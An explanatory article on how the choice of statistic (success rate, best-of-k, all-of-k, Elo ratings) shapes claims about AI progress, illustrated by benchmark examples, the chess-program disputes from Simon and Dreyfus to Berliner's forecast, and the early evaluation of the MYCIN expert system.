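# How the choice of performance statistic drives public disputes over AI progress

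## The numbers that sum up what an AI system can do

Researchers test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it tasks and recording which ones it gets right. A fixed set of tasks is called a benchmark, and it may include exam questions, programming jobs or simulated customer requests. In arguments, people usually quote a performance statistic rather than the whole record. This is a single number or example that sums up how well the system did over many tasks and attempts. The same record can yield a very high figure and a very low one, both correct. One side cites a system's best result, another its worst and a third its average, and they reach conflicting views of how fast the field is moving. Such disputes date back to the chess programs of the 1950s.

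Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A full record therefore has to cover repeated attempts as well as many tasks.

### Reading a table of tasks and attempts

Here is an invented record of a system that had four attempts at each of five tasks.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
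|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 3 |
| 3 | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 2 |
| 4 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 1 |
| 5 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 |

The weakest claim the results support is an existence claim, that the system did something at least once. The system solved task 4 on its third attempt, so "it can solve task 4" is true in that sense, but the claim omits the three failed attempts.

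The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed over a stated set of tasks, which here is 10 of 20, or 50%. Under best-of-k, a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 4, that gives four tasks out of five, or 80%. Under all-of-k, a task counts as solved only if all k attempts succeed. Only task 1 passes, so the score is 20%. Technical papers usually write best-of-k as pass@k and all-of-k as pass^k.

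A reliability threshold is the success rate a system must reach on a task to count as able to do it. At a 50% threshold, this system can do tasks 1, 2 and 3, but at 80% it can do only task 1.

A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same tasks under specified conditions. Suppose that office clerks averaged 60% with one try and half an hour per task. The system is worse than the clerks by its success rate but better by its best-of-4, which gives it four tries to their one. The choice of people also matters. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), rates models by time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human in this comparison resembles a new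 hire or an outside contractor, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

Four attempts per task are also enough to estimate the statistics for a smaller k. Task 3 has two successes, so of the six possible pairs of attempts, five include at least one success and one includes two. Its best-of-2 is therefore 5/6 and its all-of-2 is 1/6. Averaging over all tasks gives a best-of-2 of 67% and an all-of-2 of 33%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, all-of-k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and best-of-k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

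### Two systems with the same average

The arithmetic is simpler when the chance of success is known. Say that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. To score nothing under best-of-k a system must fail k times running, which has probability (1 − p)^k. So:

- best-of-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- all-of-k = p^k

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each of three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

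These formulas hold for one task at a time. Applying them to a benchmark's overall average gives wrong results unless every task is equally hard for the system. For example, a hypothetical System A always solves 3 of 10 tasks and never solves the other 7, while System B has a 30% chance of solving each of the ten. Both average 30%, but the formulas give correct results from that average only for System B.

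| Statistic | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Best-of-3 | 30% | 66% |
| Best-of-10 | 30% | 97% |
| All-of-3 | 30% | 2.7% |
| All-of-10 | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Tasks above a 50% reliability threshold | 3 of 10 | none |

System A solves three of the ten tasks on its first attempt at each, and retrying doesn't help it solve any more. System B will solve nearly all ten if the user keeps retrying, but it is too unreliable to do any of them unsupervised.

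GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, come close to this pair. Both were among the 18 models that Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Each model made 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business jobs, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking, and the researchers checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state.

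| Statistic | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Best-of-20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| All-of-20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks solved all 20 times | 231 | 68 |

By success rate the two are tied, since the one-point gap is well inside the margin of error. By best-of-20 Kimi-K3 beat all 17 other models. By all-of-20 GPT-6 Astra came second, behind Claude Opus 5. (The all-of-20 figures run slightly high. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still earns about a third of a point.)

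*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, has a similar reversal on a smaller scale. A Gemini model and a Claude Opus model each made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once and Opus solved 17, so Gemini leads on best-of-8, 76% to 68%. But Opus solved 6 tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini solved none that reliably, so Opus leads on all-of-8, 24% to zero.

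Most systems fall between A and B. Yao and colleagues, who introduced all-of-k as a measure for customer-service agents, found that the leading model of 2024 solved about 61% of simulated retail requests and had an all-of-8 of about 25%. If every request had been equally hard for the model, its all-of-8 would have been 2%. The model must have solved some requests almost every time and others only some of the time.

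Comparing best-of-k with all-of-k also helps explain why an average fell. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that solves nine out of ten tasks on all four attempts. If the model loses the ability to solve three of the nine, best-of-4 and all-of-4 both drop from 90% to 60%. If it instead becomes erratic, and solves each of the nine on some attempts but not all four, best-of-4 stays at 90% while all-of-4 falls to zero.

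*Bank-World* points out that all-of-k is the chance that k fresh attempts all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the test set-up (the prompts, tools and controlling software around the model) stays fixed. Li and colleagues reset their database for every attempt, because an attempt that starts from a database partly changed by an earlier one is a different experiment.

### What one success or one failure proves

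If an AI system solves a hard problem without access to the answer, and the check is sound, that one success disproves the claim "AI cannot solve this," even if the system fails later. One failure likewise disproves "it always gets this right." Neither result establishes how often the system succeeds. A screenshot of a silly mistake or an impressive success may show something the system does only once in ten thousand attempts.

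Reports of an AI success usually omit the number of attempts. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a person who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one success. An audience that sees only that success cannot tell the system from one that never fails.

Failures need a further check before they count even as counterexamples. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single wrong answer can come from a random slip, ambiguous wording, or grading software that misread the reply. Repeated failures can mislead too. Anthropic advises developers that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken.

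Still, if the task is sound, repeated failure does put an upper limit on the success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a standard approximation: after K attempts with no success, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/K. This comes from solving (1 − p)^K = 0.05 for p, the success rate at which K straight failures would have a one-in-twenty chance. For 128 attempts, the limit is 2.3%. Likewise, a perfect record over 128 attempts leaves room for a failure rate of up to 2.3%. In practice, then, saying that a system cannot do a task, or never fails at it, means that its success or failure rate is below some limit.

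### Which number to ask for

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses the average to measure how a typical single attempt goes, best-of-k to measure whether retries can turn failure into success, and all-of-k to measure whether success is repeatable. Which statistic to ask for depends on what happens to failed attempts.

Best-of-k is the right figure for a discovery that somebody can check. If a mathematician runs a model a thousand times on an open problem and a computer verifies each proof, 999 bad proofs cost money but do no other harm. The claim should include that cost. Tom Cunningham of METR, in the note *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), treats a score as a function of spending, and best-of-k as one way of spending. With independent retries, the expected cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by p.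 System B needs 3.3 attempts on average for any task, while System A would never solve seven of its ten tasks, however much was spent. Best-of-k also loses its meaning without a reliable check, because somebody then has to pick out the correct answer. Cunningham cites research in which methods for choosing among answers without an automatic checker stopped improving after several hundred samples.

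For unsupervised work, the appropriate statistic is all-of-k, the chance that all k jobs succeed, where k is the number of jobs between human inspections. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 jobs without an error. If a person reviews every result, the plain success rate is more useful because it predicts how much work will need fixing.

It is harder to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. The developer needs best-of-k with k as large as the number of attempts an attacker would be willing to make. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of failing every attempt in a 128-attempt test, but an attacker who tries 10,000 times should expect about ten successes.

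Some testers report several statistics instead of choosing one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, gives best-of-3, the average and all-of-3, and many models' best-of-3 scores are two to three times their all-of-3 scores. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts reduce the uncertainty about performance on the benchmark's tasks but cannot make up for tasks that differ from the work people care about.

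### Why a percentage has no natural unit

Raising a success rate from 10% to 20% and raising it from 80% to 90% are both gains of ten percentage points. The first gain is much larger if you compare successes, because it doubles them while the second adds only an eighth. The second is larger if you compare failures, because it halves them while the first removes only a ninth.

Other scales give different results. Cunningham observes that where reliability matters, going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. He describes a measure called the "number of nines", equal to −log10(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 90% is one nine, and 99% is two. On this scale, the step from 80% to 90% is almost six times the step from 10% to 20%.

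*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. On that curve the two ten-point gains are equal, and each is about twice as large as a gain from 45% to 55%. The gains are equal because of the curve's shape, which Ho and colleagues chose mainly for simplicity. They also had to set the zero and the size of the unit by convention. In related methods that score a model question by question, two models with the same percentage can receive different ability estimates depending on which questions they miss, as *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes.

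The mix of tasks distorts the scale further. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points there means 60 more solved problems. It could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics or one new trick that solves 60 similar problems, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Lizka accepts such scores as a rough ranking but doesn't trust them to measure how far apart systems are.

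Some measures have units. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their expected score against each other, and the time horizon is measured in hours. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes a test that grades puzzles in bits, where each extra bit doubles the search effort that a solution needs. Most public arguments about AI progress instead use percentages, often plotted against time. Such a curve has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast the models are improving, so flattening alone is not evidence of a slowdown.

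## Chess programs, 1957 to 1988

Chess players had a numerical scale of strength long before most of AI had anything similar, but the first long dispute about chess programs took place almost without it. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a talk to operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management decisions. He had written it with Allen Newell, and it contained four predictions for the next ten years:

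- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

The blog Conversable Economist reprints long passages of Simon's talk, including his evidence. Simon warned that examples of successful programs were "still very few" and then listed them. One program could tell a picture of the letter O from a picture of the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs in logic. Others designed small electric motors, composed music and played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several knew "the rudiments of chess". All of these are claims that a program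 could do a particular task. Simon also cited the speed of research, but he had no measure of it. He could hardly have had one for chess, since the programs he could point to were about a year old.

### Two selections from one record

Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared the predictions with what programs had done so far. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he saw dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. His main chess example was the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced in 1958. A ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960. Dreyfus concluded that no chess program could "play even amateur chess".

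He also quoted the successes that enthusiasts had been reporting, so his paper holds both selections side by side.

| Program | What its supporters reported | What Dreyfus reported |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos chess program, 1956 | It beat a beginner | It played on a board of six squares by six, and nine years later programs still played badly, now on a full board |
| Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program, 1958 | It was "good in the opening" | It lost its five or six games, the last to a child |
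| Logic Theorist, 1957 | It proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook | Another program, which used no rules of thumb, proved all 52 in under five minutes |
| Geometry program, 1959 | It found a proof that mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years | Pappus had published the proof in about 300 AD |
| Simon's endgame program, early 1960s | It found combinations as difficult as any in chess history | It handled only endings in which the attacker keeps giving check |

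The geometry proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, one of the first theorems schoolchildren learn. The usual school proof draws an extra line down the middle of the triangle, but the program's proof did not need one. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby wrote in a review that such a proof would have earned a mathematician the highest praise. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus and remarked that computers were still a long way from the important theorem due by 1967.

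Claims about chess programs became stronger as people repeated them. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that their program was not yet fully debugged and that they could say little about its behaviour beyond the opening. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a conference that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle of the game. At the same conference the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play a good game. Dreyfus had checked, and he was right that no program had done either.

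But his own evidence was statistically weak. If a program loses all six of its games against weak opponents, its chance of winning such a game could still be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence. The quality of the moves, which anyone who knew chess could judge, made the conclusion reasonable. Newell, Shaw and Simon had themselves called their program and its two predecessors "mediocre".

Only the Logic Theorist came with a proper success rate, 73%, and the second program's perfect score showed that this figure was a poor measure of how hard the theorems were. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes on machine translation, had identified the general trouble. Researchers had solved many translation problems quickly and so felt that a working system was close, but these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

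### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus also taught, replied in a long, angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He denied that Simon had hidden anything. He wrote that much of Dreyfus's analysis took technical problems that Simon and Newell had themselves reported in particular programs and treated them as obstacles for every possible program.

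Papert's first complaint was that Dreyfus's evidence was old. Most of the programs in Dreyfus's paper came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest work. A historian of physics could ignore the last ten years without much harm, Papert wrote, but AI had only begun in the early 1950s. Dreyfus discussed chess as though nothing had happened since the child's victory in 1960. A reader who sees only the first programs in each area will find early success and no later progress.

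Papert's second complaint was about the form of the question. Dreyfus asked "can computers play chess, yes or no?" Papert answered "Some computers can play chess to some degree", and he thought any sensible assessment needed finer grades of both computers and play. He applied the same point to the size of machines. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were too much for the computers of the 1950s, he argued, Dreyfus had never considered whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better, and so had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from some very small ones.

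Third, a bad result may reflect bugs or poor settings in one program. The early chess programs played so few games that Papert was almost certain they were full of errors, and a lost game does not reveal whether the method or the code was at fault. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt, who wrote the MIT chess program Mac Hack, recalls an earlier MIT program that examined the four most promising moves at the first step, then four, three, three, two, two, one and one. At the last two steps, it considered only its top-ranked move. Greenblatt called this "almost pure noise" and searched 15 moves at each of the first two steps instead. The older program's losses would have reflected those settings and shown very little about what computers can do.

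Papert also noticed that Dreyfus's standard of success shifted. Dreyfus argued that a machine could not pick winners at the races because it would have to leave out some factor, such as a horse's allergy, and would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. This argument compares the machine's worst case with the best human answer, a test that people also fail because anyone will sometimes do worse than someone else.

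He was less convincing on how far programs had come. He wrote that Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, played "creditably good tournament chess", but he did not give its rating. He also relied a good deal on a single game, which he had arranged in 1967 and in which Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the moves under Dreyfus's sentence "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus replied that this misrepresented him, because he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

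The sentence may well have been true in 1965, since Greenblatt did not start writing Mac Hack until late 1966. But in the same paper's summary, Dreyfus also forecast that significant developments in two of four kinds of intelligent activity would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, and he put chess in one of those two. Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as a significant development. If it did not, because it was no world champion, he argued, Dreyfus had no grounds for calling researchers deluded, since most of them hoped only for ordinary human competence. If it did, the reasoning that had misled Dreyfus about chess could not be trusted about translation or vision. The second half of the argument is stronger. Dreyfus could have given up chess and kept his theory, but he would have lost the stagnation in chess as evidence for it.

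The game against Dreyfus proved little about how well Mac Hack played, because a win over one player of unknown strength cannot be turned into a rating. Papert wrote that the program had trounced Dreyfus. Simon called the game a cliffhanger "between two woodpushers", according to *MacHack Attack*, a history by billwall on Chess.com. Dreyfus came close to winning the program's queen before it checkmated him. Greenblatt thought Dreyfus overrated his own play.

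Later accounts also distorted Dreyfus's side of the quarrel. He had reported that a program lost a single game to a child. The history on Chess.com says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, and *MacHack VI*, an article on CASTAC's anthropology blog, says he believed a computer could not beat a human, even a child.

### The Elo formula

By 1967 a better measure was available. The United States Chess Federation gave its tournament players ratings by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo had worked out, and Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, sets it out step by step. A win counts as one point, a draw as half and a loss as nothing. If a player has rating R and the opponent has rating Q, the player's expected score is

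E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

Players with equal ratings expect to score half a point per game. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. (The federation at first used a slightly different curve, which gave 75% for a lead of 200.) Unlike a gap between benchmark percentages, a gap of 200 points means the same between two beginners as between two masters, because the expected score depends only on the difference in ratings.

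After each event the federation adjusts a player's rating in proportion to S − E, the actual score minus the expected one. A player who scores as expected keeps the same rating. In the Computer History Museum interview, Greenblatt says, for example, that a player rated 100 points above the opponent might gain three points for a win and lose seven for a defeat.

A performance rating is calculated from a single event. It is the rating at which a player's expected scores against that event's opponents add up to the player's actual score. For example, half a point from five games is a score of 10%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 380 points, so if the opponents averaged 1600, the performance rating is about 1220. A player who wins every game has no finite performance rating.

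Five games give only a rough measure of a player's strength. If the opponents are equally strong and no game is drawn, chance alone moves a five-game performance rating by about 155 points in a typical event, and by about 300 points or more in either direction in one event in twenty.

### Mac Hack's ratings

Mac Hack entered its first tournament, the Massachusetts Amateur Championship, on 21 January 1967. The computer stayed in its laboratory, connected by telephone to a teleprinter at the Boston chess club. A player at the club typed in the opponent's moves and made the program's replies on the board. The table below gives the program's record and, for each figure, an invented headline that it would support.

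| Date | Figure | Kind of figure | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | Half a point from 5 games | Result of the first tournament | Computer fails to win a game |
| January 1967 | 1239 | Provisional rating after those games | Computer joins the weaker club players |
| June 1967 | 1338 | Provisional rating | Computer gains 100 points in five months |
| End of 1967 | 1493 | Provisional rating, from 10 to 24 games | Computer equals the average tournament player |
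| End of 1968 | 1529 | Rating | Computer's progress slows to a crawl |
| Uncertain, probably 1967 | 1720 | Rating of the strongest player it beat | Computer beats a good club player |
| Uncertain | 1880 | Rating of the strongest player it drew with | Computer holds one of the top amateurs |
| Uncertain, probably 1967 | 1820 | Best performance rating in one tournament | Computer reaches the top amateur class |

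The first four rows come from chess federation publications of the time, which Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) reproduces. The best results come from Greenblatt, as quoted in a history on ChessBase by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who has written chess programs. Greenblatt also said there that he believed the official rating was 1523, within a few points of the figure for the end of 1968.

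Two other ratings are in common use. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, "the level of a good high-school player", and Hans Berliner, whose forecast is discussed below, used about 1440. Both fall between the program's June and December 1967 ratings. All four figures, 1239, 1400, 1440 and 1523, are consistent with a program that improved by about 250 points in its first year and very little after that. Greenblatt had mostly turned to other work by then.

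The 1820 is a best-of-k score, the program's performance rating in its best event. Greenblatt recalled about half a dozen tournaments. Over six events of five games each, a player whose true strength stayed at 1500 would expect a best performance rating of nearly 1700 by luck alone. Over 18 events, the number billwall gives for the period up to 1969, the expected best is about 1780, not far below 1820. The win over the 1720 player needs no special explanation either, because a 1500 player has an expected score of 22% against such an opponent and should win sooner or later.

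The organisers paired Mac Hack with Carl Wagner, rated 2163, for its first game. At a rating of 1239, Mac Hack had an expected score of about half a percent, so its loss gave almost no information about its strength. CASTAC reports that one newspaper nevertheless ran the headline "MIT Computer Loses to Human in Chess".

How good a rating of 1500 is depends on the comparison group. The average federation member was rated around 1500, so Mac Hack was an ordinary tournament player by the end of 1967. Most people who play chess never enter a tournament, though, and *Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, puts the program above most casual players. In *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, Kuck (1968) called it the first program to play a creditable amateur tournament game and noted that it had won a trophy for class D, which required it to beat only the other entrants rated from 1200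 to 1399.

The test set-up kept changing too. Krakauer, who followed the games from the laboratory, writes in *Mac Hack VI competes* that Greenblatt never entered exactly the same program twice and sometimes altered it from one day to the next. At first the programmers decided when to accept a draw, and they might shorten the program's search if the clock was running down. After the federation objected, Greenblatt wrote code to make those decisions.

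Accounts of the one draw in the first tournament differ. Krakauer remembers that the programmers offered it in the last round to an elderly local player, who accepted. The published moves instead end with the opponent, J. Conroy, giving check repeatedly. The totals also differ. Chess.com gives three wins, twelve losses and three draws for 1967, while Greenblatt recalls four wins in the first three tournaments alone. The best evidence is the federation's rating lists, printed at the time, which marked the ratings as provisional with an asterisk.

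### Levy's bet

In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of AI, lost a friendly game at a party to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him £500 that it would not. *The History of Computer Chess*, an article on Chess.com, quotes Levy as earning £895 a year then and reports that McCarthy shared the stake with the party's host, the AI researcher Donald Michie. Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined the bet against Levy, and the total more than doubled, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

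To win his bet, Levy had to avoid losing a match to any program for ten years. The terms specified the player, the deadline and the event that would settle the question, which Simon's prediction and Dreyfus's reply had not done.

Levy says in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* that no program was good enough to be worth a challenge match until 1977. In August 1978, in Toronto, he won the bet by beating CHESS 4.7, a Northwestern University program and the strongest of its day, by 3.5 to 1.5, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. He also beat Mac Hack that year, according to the list of its games on the database Chessgames, *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*.

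Levy clearly won the bet, but that result alone did not show how close the program had come. CHESS 4.7 scored 30% of the points, which by the Elo formula puts it about 150 rating points below Levy, though five games leave a wide margin of error. Papert, who had criticised Dreyfus for asking a yes-or-no question about chess, lost money on a bet that was itself a yes-or-no question. In December 1989, eleven years later than McCarthy had predicted, the Carnegie Mellon University program Deep Thought beat Levy by four games to none.

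### Berliner's forecast

In July 1988 Hitech, another program from Carnegie Mellon, won the Pennsylvania state championship, and its developers estimated its new rating at 2405. Hans Berliner, who led the project and was a former world correspondence chess champion, listed the best program's rating from Mac Hack onwards in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988): about 1440 in 1966 or 1967, about 1600 in the early 1970s, about 1900 later in that decade, 2203 for the special-purpose machine Belle by 1983, and then Hitech's 2233, 2301, 2359 and 2405. The gain was 965 points in 22 years, which he rounded to 45 a year. If that pace held, a computer would be world champion by 1998.

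Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Berliner's ten-year forecast was off by one year, and Simon's, also for ten years, was off by thirty. Simon still called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and said that he would make them again for the same reasons.

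The main difference is that Berliner had a rate of improvement. Simon had a few examples of what programs could do, and even a long list of examples would not show how soon to expect the next one. Berliner had a series of measurements on a scale where a point meant the same for Mac Hack and for Hitech, and a target on that scale. He does not state the target, but ten more years at his pace leads to about 2850. If Simon's programs of 1957 had been rated 1200, a generous estimate, they would have needed to gain 165 points a year to reach 2850 by 1967, nearly four times the pace programs later sustained. For McCarthy to win his bet, Mac Hack would have had to gain about 90 points a year to rise from 1493 to the level of an international master, roughly 2400. At Berliner's pace that takes 20 years, to 1988, and Levy lost to a program in 1989.

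Ratings could also be expected to rise in a fairly straight line over time. A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies. Papert put the average number of legal moves at 30, so each further move by either side multiplies the positions by 30. Shortcuts reduce the factor to about six, by Greenblatt's estimate, so a computer six times faster can look one move further in the same time. If computers speed up by the same factor every few years, the search deepens by the same number of moves each time, and ratings rise steadily as long as each extra move adds about the same number of points. Berliner linked strength to speed and depth in this way, and he mentioned that a single new chip already ran six times faster than Hitech.

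A program's strength did not depend only on its speed. Cray Blitz ran on one of the fastest computers in the world and won the tournaments for programs from 1983, but it never achieved much against people, which Berliner blamed on its poor knowledge of chess. Hitech's latest gains had come from better knowledge and searching, with no increase in speed, after its developers spent about a year rebuilding and debugging the parts that recognise patterns on the board.

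One way to test how much of the forecast was luck is to draw the line through other pairs of points in Berliner's data and see when each line reaches 2850.

| Ratings used | Points a year | Year in which the line reaches 2850 |
|---|---|---|
| 1440 (1966) to 1900 (about 1978) | 38 | 2003 |
| 1440 (1966) to 2203 (1983) | 45 | 1997 |
| 1440 (1966) to 2405 (1988), Berliner's choice | 44 | 1998 |
| 1239 (January 1967) to 2405 | 54 | 1996 |
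| 1820 (1967, performance rating) to 2405 | 28 | 2004 |
| 1440 (1966) to 2507 (July 1988, performance rating) | 49 | 1995 |
| 2233 (October 1985) to 2405 | 63 | 1995 |
| 2359 (July 1986) to 2405 | 23 | 2007 |

The rating trends over long spans agree well. Someone who extended the trend in 1983 would have forecast that a computer would beat the best human player in 1997. In 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts at a computing conference could not agree whether this would ever happen, although the ratings already suggested a date.

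Projections from short spans give dates for a computer champion that range over 12 years, because progress came in jumps. Hitech's rating rose 68 points between October and December 1985 but only 46 in the two years after July 1986. The projected date also depends on the choice of statistic. Starting from Mac Hack's best performance rating instead of an ordinary one delays it by six years, and ending with Hitech's performance rating of 2507 in Pennsylvania brings it forward by three.

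Berliner attributes part of the unevenness to Hitech's opponents. Much of the rise to 2359 in 1986 came from players who did not take Hitech seriously and threw away winning positions. By 1988, though, about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer, and about 80% of the rest seemed well prepared for Hitech. Some said openly that they had collected and studied every Hitech game they could find. A person with the same rating would seldom have faced so much preparation. The slow progress from 1986 to 1988 therefore partly reflects a 1986 rating that was too high and opponents who had become harder to beat.

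The ratings in this series are less comparable than they look, because Mac Hack earned its 1440 against opponents who had mostly never seen a chess program, while Hitech earned its 2405 against opponents who had studied one. Hitech's rating therefore probably understates the progress in chess skill. It may still be the better number for a forecast about the world champion, who would also prepare.

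Hitech's results also depended heavily on the strength of its opponents. Berliner gives its scores by class of opponent for the 52 games it played between August 1987 and July 1988. It won all 15 games against players below 2200, and scored 14.5 to 6.5 against masters and 3 to 1 against senior masters (2400 to 2499). Against the top 50 players in the United States it took one point from eight games. An enthusiast could have quoted the 15 wins and a sceptic the one point from eight, and Berliner's single rating covers both. Eight games are too few to show that Hitech did worse against top players than its rating implied. If those opponents averaged 2600, for example, its expected score under the rating formula would have been two points, one more than it got.

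Berliner had good reasons to project the ratings along a straight line, but he had some luck with the year he predicted. He did not say how he had fixed the champion's level, and an error of 45 points would have moved the date by a year. He expected the best players to keep finding weaknesses until programmers had removed most of them, and nobody could predict when that would happen. He also implicitly assumed that someone would keep funding the work. In 1989 Hitech and Deep Thought each beat a well-known grandmaster, and according to the Computer History Museum, the prospect of beating the world champion drew IBM into the contest. The project that became Deep Blue began late that year, after Berliner had made his forecast, and he could not have predicted it from the 1966 to 1988 ratings.

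## Expert systems, 1974 to 1990

Berliner could measure Hitech against rated players. In the 1970s AI researchers also began building programs to do the work of doctors and engineers, and nobody publishes ratings for those professions. Anyone claiming that such a program was as good as a specialist first had to measure how well specialists performed.

Researchers called these programs expert systems. The builders interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, usually hundreds of them. One rule in R1, a program that planned the assembly of computers, is roughly that if the current job is to fit a certain type of module into a cabinet, and enough slots are free, then the next job is to check for panel space. The program applies the rules that match the facts it has, and their conclusions make further rules apply. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*,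 wrote that the word "expert" was meant to suggest narrowness as well as competence. Like Papert on chess, they thought it more useful to ask how well a program did on a specific set of tasks than whether it was an expert.

MYCIN, built at Stanford University, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give a patient with a serious infection, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. It asked questions one at a time at a computer terminal, then recommended drugs and doses. It first covered blood infections, and its developers later added meningitis.

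### Two scores of 75%

By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred cases through MYCIN, and the doctors on the project liked its advice. In their chapter *The Problem of Evaluation*, the developers recall worrying that praise from colleagues would not be enough, because critics had faulted many AI projects for relying on anecdotes. Edward Shortliffe therefore ran a formal test for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients and gave it an approval rating of just under 75%.

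The developers found this result encouraging but thought it too low for a true expert. They wanted a majority of specialists to approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any hospital used it. They had no evidence that any person or program could reach 90%.

In the mid-1970s they repeated the test with better rules and ten specialists as judges, five of them from outside Stanford. The judges received copies of the patients' charts and a small fee, but some took more than a year to return the forms. The approval rate was again about 75%.

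In both tests the judges knew that the advice came from a computer, and they seemed to judge it more harshly than they would have judged a colleague's. One complained that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Because specialists disagree so much, the team also began to wonder whether 75% was close to the highest score anyone could get. To find out, they had to put human prescriptions through the same test without telling the judges which ones were MYCIN's.

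### Ten prescribers and eight judges

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan et al., 1979) describes the new test. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten meningitis patients from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a hospital resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case up to the point where treatment began. The eight people could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment that the hospital had actually given was the tenth prescription for each patient.

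Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which they received in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist judged it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

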